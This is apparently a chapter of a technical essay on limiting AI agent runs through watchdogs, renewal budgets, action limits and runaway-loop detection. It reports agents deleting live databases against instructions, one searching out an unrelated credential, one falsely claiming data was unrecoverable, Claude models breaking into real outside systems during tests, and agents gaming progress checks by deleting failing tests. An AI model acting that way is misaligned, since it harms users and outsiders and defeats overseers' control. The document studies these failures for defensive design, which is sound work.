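| Heartbeat from a background thread | The scaffold's process is running | One waiting forever for a tool |
| Turns completed at a normal rate | The model and the tools are responding | One that keeps re-editing the same files |
| Fewer failing tests | The measured result has improved | One that has deleted the failing tests |

A service therefore needs a watchdog for hangs and a separate progress test for renewing work periods. Bai and colleagues observed agents reopening the same files. If renewal required only a heartbeat, those agents would get as many periods as the cap allowed.

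### Clementine

Clementine was a US spacecraft that mapped the Moon in 1994 to test military sensor technology. It left lunar orbit on May 3 to fly past the asteroid Geographos. On May 7, according to NASA, a computer problem caused a thruster to fire until it had used up the propellant. The spacecraft tumbled out of control and never reached the asteroid. The Naval Research Laboratory, whose staff managed the program, also attributes the failure to a computer glitch.

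Ganssle gives a fuller account, though from outside the mission. The processor could operate the thrusters but was supposed to do so only in emergencies. It encountered a type of arithmetic error that the software had handled about 3,000 times before. This time, the data reaching Earth became nonsensical and then froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally closed the thruster valves, but almost no fuel remained and the spacecraft was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute.

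The designers had foreseen a stuck thruster and written a timeout to shut it off, but the timeout was part of the software that hung, so it hung too. The processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, which the project left unused over the objections of the lead software designer.

The timeout shows why a limit shouldn't depend on the program it limits. An agent scaffold that checks the time only between turns has the same weakness. The unused watchdog is a less certain example. Ganssle blames the loss on the lack of a few lines of watchdog code, but also reports the software team's view that a simple watchdog might not have caught this failure. If the crashed program had kept sending the signal, the timer would never have expired.

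Controllers had already revived the spacecraft with hardware resets about 16 times before this crash. A watchdog would have reacted faster each time, but the resets were also a warning that the software needed repair. The National Research Council's *Mission Implementation*, from its 1997 review of the mission, reports that Clementine launched before its developers had written and tested all the software, and that the operations team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping. The council thought another six to eight months of preparation would have been much more realistic.

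### Mars Pathfinder

Mars Pathfinder landed on July 4, 1997, and its computer later began resetting itself. Reeves, who led the flight software team, explains why in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997), written partly to correct a second-hand account circulating by email.

Pathfinder's software moved data between the computer and its instruments in cycles of an eighth of a second. One task distributed the data from each cycle, and another scheduled the next. At the end of every cycle, the scheduling task checked that the distribution task had finished. The resets came from the following sequence:

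1. A low-priority weather task took a lock, which stops other tasks from using a shared resource at the same time.
2. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The high-priority distribution task needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task had no chance to release the lock.
5. The scheduling task woke up, found the distribution task unfinished and triggered a reset.

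Engineers call this priority inversion, because a low-priority task delays a high-priority one. No task had crashed, and limiting every loop would not have prevented the delay. The software caught the fault because it checked whether a specific piece of work had met its deadline. A heartbeat that showed only that the computer was running would not have detected it.

In the second-hand account *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*, Jones (1997) calls this check a watchdog timer and says each reset lost data. According to Reeves, the spacecraft kept the data it had already collected, as long as it had power, but put off the rest of the day's activities until the next day. In Reeves's account, another task on the same processor performed the check, so it was less independent than a hardware watchdog and would probably have failed in a complete lockup like Clementine's.

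A reset did so little harm because the team had planned for it. The software could recover an interrupted activity, although the team didn't use this feature until later in the mission. The engineers had also designed and tested the software to get through several resets during the descent through the Martian atmosphere. They had even seen the fault before landing, but they couldn't reproduce it and gave it a low priority, partly because they knew the spacecraft would recover. Reeves defends that decision because the landing software mattered more. Still, the resets didn't remove the cause, and the fault kept returning until the team fixed it.

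To find the cause, the engineers repeated the same activities on a copy of the system on Earth while a tool recorded the sequence of events. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They fixed it with a setting called priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the task waiting for it. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Woehr, 1999) adds that the spacecraft carried two copies of its control software, and the team always left one of the originals in place while patching. JPL's 2009 coding standard, which lists Reeves among its contributors, advises programmers to avoid locks for shared data where they can.

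An agent service needs similar records, because automatic restarts can hide a fault. Ganssle describes a product that had slowly become less responsive to users. Its watchdog was resetting it up to several thousand times a second without alerting the users or the manufacturer. A service that restarts stalled agents should count the restarts, deduct them from the job's budget, and save the events leading up to each one.

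### Runtime assurance

A watchdog responds after something has gone wrong, while runtime assurance tries to act when the system can still avoid harm. A complex component does the work, a simple monitor checks whether the system is within safe limits, and a simple fallback takes over when the monitor finds that the system is about to leave them. Engineers verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch to the fallback, so they don't have to prove that the complex component always behaves well.

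Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early form, the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Sha also co-wrote a 1990 paper that, as Jones notes, explained priority inversion and how to prevent it.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose an aircraft needs 300 meters of height to pull out of a dive and can lose another 50 meters between two checks. The monitor must act at 350 meters, even though the aircraft is not yet in immediate danger. The $3.30 cutoff in the cost example works the same way, since it leaves enough money for the most expensive response that might still arrive.

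The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter applies this idea to a human pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. The system only has to calculate whether the aircraft can still climb away, so it doesn't need to predict what the pilot will do or judge how well the pilot flies.

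Aviation engineers use the same arrangement for software that ordinary methods can't fully verify, such as an autopilot that includes a neural network. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, which at first applied to unmanned aircraft. If the neural network steers toward the edge of the permitted area, for example, a verified monitor can hand control to a conventional autopilot that turns the aircraft back. For similar reasons, the FAA advises protecting critical software while it runs, as well as analyzing it beforehand.

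### What could take over from an agent

An agent has no standard equivalent of pulling up, so its developers have to choose a fallback for each kind of job. An agent that edits a separate copy of a codebase can stop and keep the last version that passed the tests. A customer service agent can pass the conversation to a person, if one is on duty. An agent that adjusts the number of servers behind a website could return control to the fixed rules it replaced, such as adding a server when the average load exceeds 70%.

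Handing the job to another copy of the same model would be a poor fallback. *Crash and Burn* (Ganssle, 2000) describes how the European rocket Ariane 5 lost its guidance system in 1996. The main unit shut down after a number became too large for the space allotted to it. The backup ran identical code and shut down because of the same error. The rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. A second copy of an agent with the same context is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. A different model may avoid some of them, but nobody can verify it as thoroughly as they can a short script.

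A simple fallback can also fail if nobody has tested it. In December 1998, the spacecraft NEAR shut down its engine during a maneuver because a brief sideways vibration, normal for the spacecraft, exceeded a limit in its software. NEAR then switched to a safe mode, but the script for that mode lacked some necessary commands. By the time the spacecraft stabilized, it had lost 29 kilograms of propellant, and it reached its asteroid 13 months late. According to Ganssle, a correct version of the script existed, but in a different copy of the software with the same version number.

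Agent developers can follow a practical rule from NEAR and trigger the fallback regularly on test jobs. The tests should include runs that stop halfway through an edit or a tool call, because the fallback will rarely be needed at a convenient moment.

The monitor is the harder part to transfer. Software can measure an agent's spending, running time and use of permissions, just as it can measure an aircraft's height. There is no comparably simple way to measure whether a legal argument is becoming misleading or a program's design is getting worse. Runtime assurance can therefore keep an agent within measurable limits, but the quality of the work still depends on the gate.

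### Evidence for a renewal

A service can also use the no-progress rule of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which stops a loop after several attempts without improvement, to decide whether to renew a work period. But if the service compares each period only with the previous one, an agent could keep running without making overall progress. Suppose the job is to fix 40 failing tests, and the service renews whenever fewer tests fail than at the end of the previous period. If the service also tolerates one period without improvement, an agent could break a test in one period, repair it in the next, and be renewed forever.

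Requiring a new record is safer. The service stores the lowest number of failing tests so far and grants a renewal only if the agent beats it. The record starts at 40, so it can fall at most 40 times, and the job is complete when it reaches zero. The job therefore takes at most 40 periods, or $160 at $4 each, even without a separate cap. This is a termination argument in which the record is the decreasing quantity. The cap of three renewals lowers the maximum to $16.

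The service has to run the tests itself, from a copy that the agent can't edit. It should also require that tests which passed at the start still pass. Otherwise an agent could lower the number of failures on the list by breaking something else.

### Checkpoints, resumable jobs and expiring permissions

Renewal is useful only if the next period can pick up where the last one stopped, using a saved state called a checkpoint. For a coding agent, the checkpoint would include the files, the test results, a short account of what the agent has tried, and how much of its budget it has used, so that a crash doesn't reset the budget. The service should keep the last version that passed its checks as well as the latest one, for the same reason that Pathfinder's engineers kept an unmodified copy of their original software.

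A resumable workflow goes further by recording each completed step, so that after an interruption the software skips the steps already done. But if an agent sends a payment and the system crashes before recording the payment, the agent might send it again on restarting. The usual remedy is to give every action a unique number, which the receiving system uses to recognize and reject duplicates. This works for payment systems that support such numbers, but many tools agents use, including ordinary email, don't support them.

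An agent's permissions can expire along with its work period. If a period may last 30 minutes, the service can issue a password or access key that stops working after 35. The key still expires if the agent and its supervisor both hang. When LiteLLM's counters expire, by contrast, the agent gets a new allowance. The key's expiry doesn't cancel a command that another system has already accepted, though, so a long database operation may continue after the agent has lost access.

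### When renewals become automatic

Critics of renewable budgets can object that people will approve every request. In the example, 25 jobs with up to three renewals each could produce 75 requests a day. At four minutes per request, reviewing them would take five hours, and a reviewer with other work would soon stop reading them closely. The budget would then only divide a run into shorter periods, without limiting its total length.

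The service can avoid this by letting software decide the first three renewals by a fixed rule. A person sees a job only when it has stalled or used all four periods, so each job they review has failed an explicit test. In the earlier example, that would be eight jobs a day, or about half an hour of review at the same rate. If the person extends a job, the extension needs its own limit.

A fixed rule can weaken over time too. Somebody may raise the cap after a promising job hits it, and then raise it again after the next one. A programming error may also cause a missing test result to count as a pass. Ganssle advises engineers to design the switch that turns off a watchdog during debugging so that a missing part leaves the watchdog on. Likewise, the service should not grant a job another period when evidence is missing. Operators can check this by occasionally submitting an impossible job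 and confirming that the service stops it after one period.

### When the evidence is unreliable

Progress is often invisible for a while, so a strict rule will stop some good jobs. Suppose a good job needs four periods, and each has a 20% chance of showing no measurable progress. If the job ends after one period without measurable progress, its chance of passing all three renewal checks is 0.8³, or about 51%. If it ends only after two such periods in a row, the chance rises to about 93%.

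The lenient rule costs more when the job is hopeless. Suppose a hopeless job appears to make progress in 30% of periods by chance. It uses an average of 1.4 periods ($5.67) under the strict rule and 2.9 periods ($11.49) under the lenient rule. The cost cannot exceed $16 under either rule, so an operator can experiment with the progress test without risking the budget. These averages assume that periods are independent, whereas an agent that is stuck will often stay stuck.

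Deliberate gaming is more serious than chance, because an agent that has found a shortcut can use it in every period. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that deleting the faulty item was often enough to pass their gates, which suggests the kind of shortcut to expect. A progress test is usually easier to satisfy than a final gate because it requires only some improvement. An agent could split one real fix into three small ones and get three renewals. The cap limits how much such an agent can spend, and the work still has to pass the final gate.

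Renewals are least suited to exploratory jobs. If an agent looking for the cause of a bug earns a renewal for each possible cause it rules out, it could fill its list with causes that are easy to dismiss. Where no reliable measure of progress exists, it may be better for an operator to give the job a single $16 period and have a person read the result. The worst-case cost is the same as with renewals, and the agent has no reason to spend time producing evidence of progress.

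## The case that limits on actions matter more than limits on length

All the limits discussed so far count turns, tokens, money or time. But an agent with a $16 budget could delete a customer database for a few cents, while another could read files for a thousand turns and harm nobody. Some people who have experienced such accidents conclude that the length of a run is a poor measure of its danger, and they would restrict what an agent can do before limiting how long it runs.

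People who make this case favor four kinds of protection. Permissions determine which systems and data the agent can reach. Isolation keeps the agent's work away from live systems. Human approval holds a risky action until a person agrees to it, and reversibility lets someone undo the action afterward. The engineering essay *Pre-Deployment Autonomy Red Lines* connects these protections through the idea of a blast radius, the most damage that a single failure can do. It argues that developers should set that maximum before the agent's first production run. Developers of flight software also work out a program's worst-case execution time in advance, but the blast radius measures damage rather than time.

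Only a small share of actions may need this kind of protection. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, which Claude classified. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the two scores often differed. Routine checks on whether computer systems were healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. This supports the argument only indirectly, because autonomy here means acting without explicit instructions, and the researchers could not see how long each run lasted.

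### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

The deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, but the agent later wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds," according to Fortune (2025).

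A usable turn cap would almost certainly not have prevented it, because turn caps generally apply to one request at a time and Lemkin kept giving the agent new ones. A cap on the whole project could have ended the project before the ninth day, but that would have ended the useful work too, and nobody had a reason to choose that cutoff.

The agent was able to delete live data because the app kept it in the same database used for development. SaaStr had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced them. Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. SaaStr believes this would have prevented the deletion, though it still sees no way to enforce a freeze on code changes.

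Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. SaaStr admits that the false report nearly kept the company from trying. People need to know how to undo an agent's actions without having to ask the agent.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The accident happened in four steps:

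1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete storage.
4. It used the token to delete the volume, which held the live database and the latest backups.

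The deletion took one call and nine seconds, but the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

An agent can find a token and use it in as few as two turns, so even the ten-turn default in OpenAI's Agents SDK would allow both. A cap low enough to prevent the deletion would also have stopped the agent from finishing its task. A time limit short enough to prevent it would have had the same problem, because a single test can take more than nine seconds.

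If the token had covered only web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion request no matter how long the agent had been running. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but as Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Crane wants the services that agents call to enforce the rules by limiting tokens by operation and requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

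The fault was not specific to agents. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same call while trying to fix a storage conflict, according to the customer's account in the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the call deleted data immediately and permanently. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to recover it.

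Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to the call the agent had used. *Pre-Deployment Autonomy Red Lines* therefore wrongly describes the customer records as permanently lost. If the delay had been in place from the start, both deletions would have been easy to undo.

### Anthropic's security tests

These deletions took seconds, so they suit the argument that length doesn't matter. The incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are a harder test because they developed over many hours. In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

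Anthropic numbered the actions in three of the runs, which makes it possible to see where a cap would have fallen.

| Model | Actions in the run | When serious harm to outsiders began | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | About action 1,400 | The session's time limit |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | About action 770 | The model, after it recognized a real company |
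| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | About action 1,820 | The outside system stopped responding |

A cap of 700 actions would have ended all three runs before the most serious harm, which is a real point in favor of length limits. But nobody had a reason to pick 700 beforehand, and the cap would have cut short legitimate work, since Opus 4.7 was still attacking its assigned target at action 1,807. The cap also would not have kept Mythos 5 within bounds, because it reached the real internet at about action 30 and had tried to open accounts and obtain money there before action 600.

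The runs had limits. Mythos 5 was preparing a second piece of malicious software when its session timed out, so the limit probably prevented further harm but came too late to stop the first. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept going until it used up its token budget, but by then it had broken into an outside system and read one person's private information.

A time limit may have helped cause an intrusion. The internal research model's target was a machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the machine disappeared, the model searched for it and ended up on other people's systems. The limits on the machine and the run were each reasonable, but the machine's expired first. If the run had ended at the same time, the model would not have gone searching.

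A way to give up might have worked better than a shorter limit. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a scaffold error blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with new instructions that allowed it to quit if the test environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

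Anthropic judged that isolation would have prevented all four incidents, however long the agents ran. This is consistent with the case for limiting actions, and it doesn't depend on how the models understood their situation, which was difficult to determine. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. But the September assessment found that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

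### More steps, more chances

Supporters of length limits can reply that every additional step is another chance to do harm. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, independent of the other steps. The earlier formula for repeated attempts then gives a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* that a run of *n* steps includes at least one harmful step. The table compares a risk of one in 1,000 per step with a risk of one in 100,000.

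| Steps in the run | Chance of harm if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of harm if *p* is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, capping a 1,000-step run at 100 steps lowers the total risk from 63% to 9.5%. Tighter permissions that make each step a hundred times less risky lower it to 1% and let the agent finish all 1,000 steps. When the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of steps times the risk per step, so halving either helps about as much. But removing a permission can eliminate the risk of a particular harm and still let the agent do other work, whereas eliminating that risk with a step limit would mean allowing no steps at all.

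A cap on steps reduces overall risk only if the remaining steps are never run. If an operator splits a 1,000-step job into ten runs of 100, each run has a 9.5% chance of causing harm, but the chance for the whole job is still 63%. Splitting the job helps if someone checks the work between runs and catches problems that would otherwise grow.

Length limits also restrict how long an error can compound. *Pre-Deployment Autonomy Red Lines* points out that the damage depends on how fast an agent acts and how long people take to notice. If an agent sends ten incorrect invoices a minute and nobody notices for three hours, it sends 1,800. A 20-minute limit would stop it at 200. The limit wouldn't prevent a nine-second deletion, but many mistakes happen more slowly.

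A shorter run is also easier to review. If a person needs ten seconds to check each step, 1,000 steps take nearly three hours and 100 take about 17 minutes. Supervision also seems to decrease as work gets more complicated. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, people were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

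### Why the steps are not independent

In practice, a few steps carry most of the risk, but the formula assumes that every step carries the same amount. In a run of 1,000 steps, for example, 992 might only read files and eight might be irreversible, which is about the proportion in Anthropic's sample. If reading is harmless and each irreversible step has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, the run has a 34% chance of causing serious harm. A cap of 900 steps removes all of this risk if the eight steps come last, but none of it if they come first. Requiring approval for irreversible steps covers all eight wherever they occur in the run.

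Risk also varies between runs. By July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had broken into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. All six used test environments from one outside company, with an internet connection that should have been closed. The risk in these environments was evidently higher than the average, and it would have been far lower in a properly sealed one.

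Once an agent starts making a mistake, it tends to continue. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next step, it stopped only 40% of the time. The model's recent actions seem to have influenced it more than an instruction from a few turns earlier.

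Separate runs can also make the same mistake. All four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same real company for the fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. Starting with a fresh context didn't prevent the mistake, because the task itself caused it.

Dependence between steps changes how harmful steps are distributed across runs, but not their expected number. If *p* is one in 1,000, an operator can expect about ten harmful steps in 100 runs of 100 steps each. If the steps are independent, those ten will mostly fall in different runs. If one harmful step leads to another, a single run may contain all ten, so fewer runs go wrong but those that do are much worse.

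The internal research model's behavior strengthens the case for an outside limit on length. It stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each group of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 94% chance of stopping within 500 actions. If its decisions were closely related, most runs might never stop by themselves. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and an operator who doesn't know either should have a limit that works in both cases.

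### Approving each action

Limits on actions work only if someone or something identifies the dangerous actions. People become less willing to do this as they gain experience. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it, but an interruption comes too late to stop an action that takes a few seconds.

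Approval would be much less tiring if agents asked only about irreversible actions. With eight such actions in 1,000, a person who spends a minute reviewing each of the eight needs eight minutes. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognize. At Railway, a deletion made through the website could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion made through the programming interface was permanent, and the command's name didn't indicate the difference. Whoever sets the rules has to know how each connected service behaves.

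Software that judges each action works inconsistently. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a model to review proposed actions and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic tested this reviewer on three of the runs that broke into outside systems. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the reviewer had instructions to allow. This kind of filter is a useful additional check, but it can't guarantee a limit on harm.

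### Limits counted by consequence

A guarantee is possible if the limit counts consequences, such as a maximum number of deletions or payments per run. Software outside the agent keeps the count and checks it before each action:

```
on each request from the agent:
    if this kind of action is not allowed: refuse
    size = records, dollars or people affected
    if used + size > limit: hold the request for a person
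    used = used + size
    perform the action
```

Suppose a customer service agent may issue at most five refunds per run, each of at most $40. The run can then refund at most 5 × $40 = $200, whether it lasts ten turns or 10,000. This is the same calculation as the flight engineers' *N* × *c*, with refunds in place of loop iterations. As with token budgets, subagents have to share the count, and an operator who wants a daily maximum needs a separate limit.

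Limits should count what an agent's actions affect, such as the number of files deleted, rather than its calls. PocketOS lost its database to one call, so a limit of one deletion per run would have allowed it. Some actions, such as deleting live storage, need a limit of zero unless a person approves them. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. It may have used very few commands, so a limit on calls might not have stopped it. At that rate, a limit of 100 files would have stopped the deletion after about a fifth of a second.

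An agent can overshoot a token budget before the software stops it, but it need not overshoot a limit on actions. The software can check the amount of a payment or the number of recipients of an email beforehand and refuse any action that would cross the limit. Deletions are harder to limit because a short command can remove an unknown number of files. The software can count the affected files first, or hold the command if it can't. Holding one action also lets the rest of the run continue, which avoids the harm that ending a run partway through can cause.

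A limit on an agent's actions fails if the agent can edit the limit or find another route to the same action. The PocketOS agent, for example, searched beyond its task for a credential. The software that counts deletions therefore has to handle every request made with a token that permits them.

Some harms are hard to count. Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users, and a rule that treated reading as harmless would have allowed it. Operators can limit the number of personal records an agent reads, but no simple count captures bad medical advice or a subtle error in a contract. Limits on consequences also don't stop an agent that only rereads the same public files. Each turn still costs money, so the operator needs a limit on length or spending as well.

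## How often agent loops run away

A runaway loop is an agent loop that keeps consuming resources because no effective limit covers it. Nobody has measured how often deployed agents get into one. Companies rarely publish their bills, and a loop noticed after an hour leaves no public trace. Researchers have instead searched source code for loops that could run away and collected complaints from users who overspent. There are also a few stories about enormous bills, but the best known is poorly documented.

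### How IAL-Scan works

The largest search for infinite agentic loops (IALs) used IAL-Scan, a static analysis tool that *When Agents Do Not Stop* presented in July 2026. The tool reads Python projects built with any of eight agent frameworks.

Searching for loop statements alone would miss many cases. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can connect a step that calls the model to a step that runs tools, then connect the tool step back to the model step. The program repeats even though the code contains no loop statement. IAL-Scan therefore includes a description of how each framework passes control between steps. The analysis proceeds as follows:

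1. IAL-Scan lists the relevant parts of the program, including model calls, tool calls, additions to the context, exits and limits.
2. It draws a graph of which part can lead to which, and finds every path that can return to its starting point.
3. It keeps the paths that an agent can reach and that repeat something costly or keep enlarging the context. It drops ordinary repetition, such as reading a long list page by page.
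4. It determines what controls whether each path continues.
5. It checks whether a limit covers the path.
6. GPT-5.5 looks at the remaining candidates and can discard those that the code shows to be harmless. People then review the rest.

In the fourth step, IAL-Scan checks whether each path is controlled by a fixed rule, such as a counter, or by the model's output, a tool's result, an outside system or an error. Some paths combine several of these. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce the required output.

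In the fifth step, IAL-Scan accepts a limit that it can verify in the code, a framework's default, or a value from the configuration. It treats a path as uncovered if the limit is missing, disabled or too weak, or if execution can bypass it.

### What IAL-Scan found

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 GitHub repositories containing 33 million lines of code. They had excluded tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. The static analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 cut these to 74 reports. Two researchers reviewed the reports independently, agreed on 94.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

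| What keeps the loop going | Confirmed faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Agents replying to one another | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries top the list, and they are easy to overlook because a developer adds them to make a program more reliable. One confirmed fault is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for other developers. Simplified, the code does this:

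```
loop forever:
    reply = model(messages)
    if reply requests no tool and contains no text:
        add "Respond with a real output." to messages
    else:
        return reply
```

Normally the loop runs once. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a line asking for a real one and tries again, which works if the problem was temporary. If the cause persists, every retry fails in the same way, and each added line makes the next request slightly longer.

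Suppose the messages start at 10,000 tokens, each retry adds ten tokens and takes two seconds, and input costs $3 per million tokens. The first hour of retries costs about $103. The loop eventually ends when the messages exceed what the model can accept and the request fails. If the maximum is 200,000 tokens, the loop runs for 19,000 calls, which take nearly 11 hours and cost about $6,000 at full price. With a cap of five retries, the program would stop after spending about 18 cents.

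### A limit has to cover the whole path

The NVIDIA code has no limit at all, so the fault is fairly easy to see. A limit in the wrong place is harder to spot. Consider a program that has an evaluator check an agent's drafts:

```
loop forever:
    draft = run the agent for at most 10 turns
    if the evaluator approves draft: return draft
    add the evaluator's objections to the task
```

This code has a working cap of ten turns, but the cap applies to each run of the agent and doesn't limit the number of runs. If the evaluator rejects 500 drafts, the agent can take 5,000 turns. Lowering the cap to five would shorten each run but still allow any number of them. The program needs a cap on the outer loop or a budget shared by all runs. With at most four drafts and ten turns per draft, the agent can take at most 40 turns.

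A fault in the open-source project bisheng shows that a loop can keep running despite a visible exit. A function there keeps calling a model for as long as the model requests tools. When the model requests a web search, the function adds the request to the messages and calls the model again. When it requests any other tool, the function executes a `break` statement, but this ends only an inner loop that goes through the list of requested tools. The outer loop then calls the model again, possibly with exactly the same messages.

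This function is also part of a wrapper that the rest of the program treats as a single model. An agent framework using the wrapper would count the whole series of calls as one model call, so even a cap of one turn would not stop the series.

### From faults in code to runaway loops

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the repositories. This figure is not an estimate of the share of agents that run away, which could be higher or lower.

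IAL-Scan probably missed some faults. To check, the researchers used Codex and a file-by-file GPT-5.5 review to search the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates. The two methods flagged 239 other places, seven of which contained real faults. IAL-Scan had therefore found 68 of the 75 known faults in these projects, but nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for missed faults. The GPT-5.5 filter may also have discarded real faults. When the researchers repeated the analysis, one run kept 70 candidates, including at least four that the original run had discarded. The researchers don't report whether those four were real faults.

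IAL-Scan also looks only for faults in a program's structure. If an agent with a cap of 1,000 turns spent 990 of them rereading the same files, IAL-Scan would not flag it. Some of the coding agents that Bai and colleagues studied did this on a smaller scale, and such repetition seems common. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarizes MAST, a study of more than 1,600 recorded runs in seven multi-agent frameworks. Repeated steps were the most frequent type of failure, at 15.7%, and agents that didn't recognize when to stop accounted for another 12.4%. These figures describe how agents behave, though, and a run with either failure can still end at a cap.

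However, a fault in code may never cause an incident. The researchers confirmed the faults by reading the code, and they describe the consequences as possible. They judged that 65 of the 68 faults could run up large bills, but a loop that repeats only when the model returns malformed text may go for years without running more than twice at a time. A repository also needed only one GitHub star to qualify, so some of the affected projects may have hardly any users.

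An attacker could make a rare fault much more common. The researchers assume that an untrusted user can't change the code but can send the agent documents, links and requests. If a loop retries whenever it fails to parse a plan, a user who can reliably cause that failure can keep the loop running at the operator's expense.

### Khan's catalogue of overspending

User reports show that overruns happen. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogues 63 confirmed incidents from 21 agent projects between 2023 and April 2026. Khan chose popular GitHub repositories that offered a budget setting or had an issue (a public report of a bug or a request) about excessive spending. Khan searched their issues for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates, and kept 110.

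Besides the 63 incidents, the 110 entries include 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases. Khan states that the catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software, but can't show what share of agents have them. The search looked for complaints about overspending, so it would tend to miss agents that stay within budget.

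To reduce this bias, Khan also looked at 20 agent projects chosen by popularity alone and found possible cases in 12. One person classified these, often from little more than an issue's title and first comment. The result suggests the problem isn't confined to the original 21 projects, but like the main catalogue, it doesn't give an incident rate.

Two people labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers or feature requests. Their agreement was high, at 0.837 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the count of 63 comes from a separate editorial grouping, which Khan says nobody can reproduce simply by filtering on those labels. The agreement score therefore supports the labels more than it supports the count.

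Khan also sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that are hard to observe | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignores | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 |

Agreement on these categories was only 0.44, so the counts are rough. Still, retry loops make up about a quarter of the entries, and a large share of the others involve something other than endless repetition. In one case, a component that monitored an agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call, which a turn cap would have counted the same as any other call.

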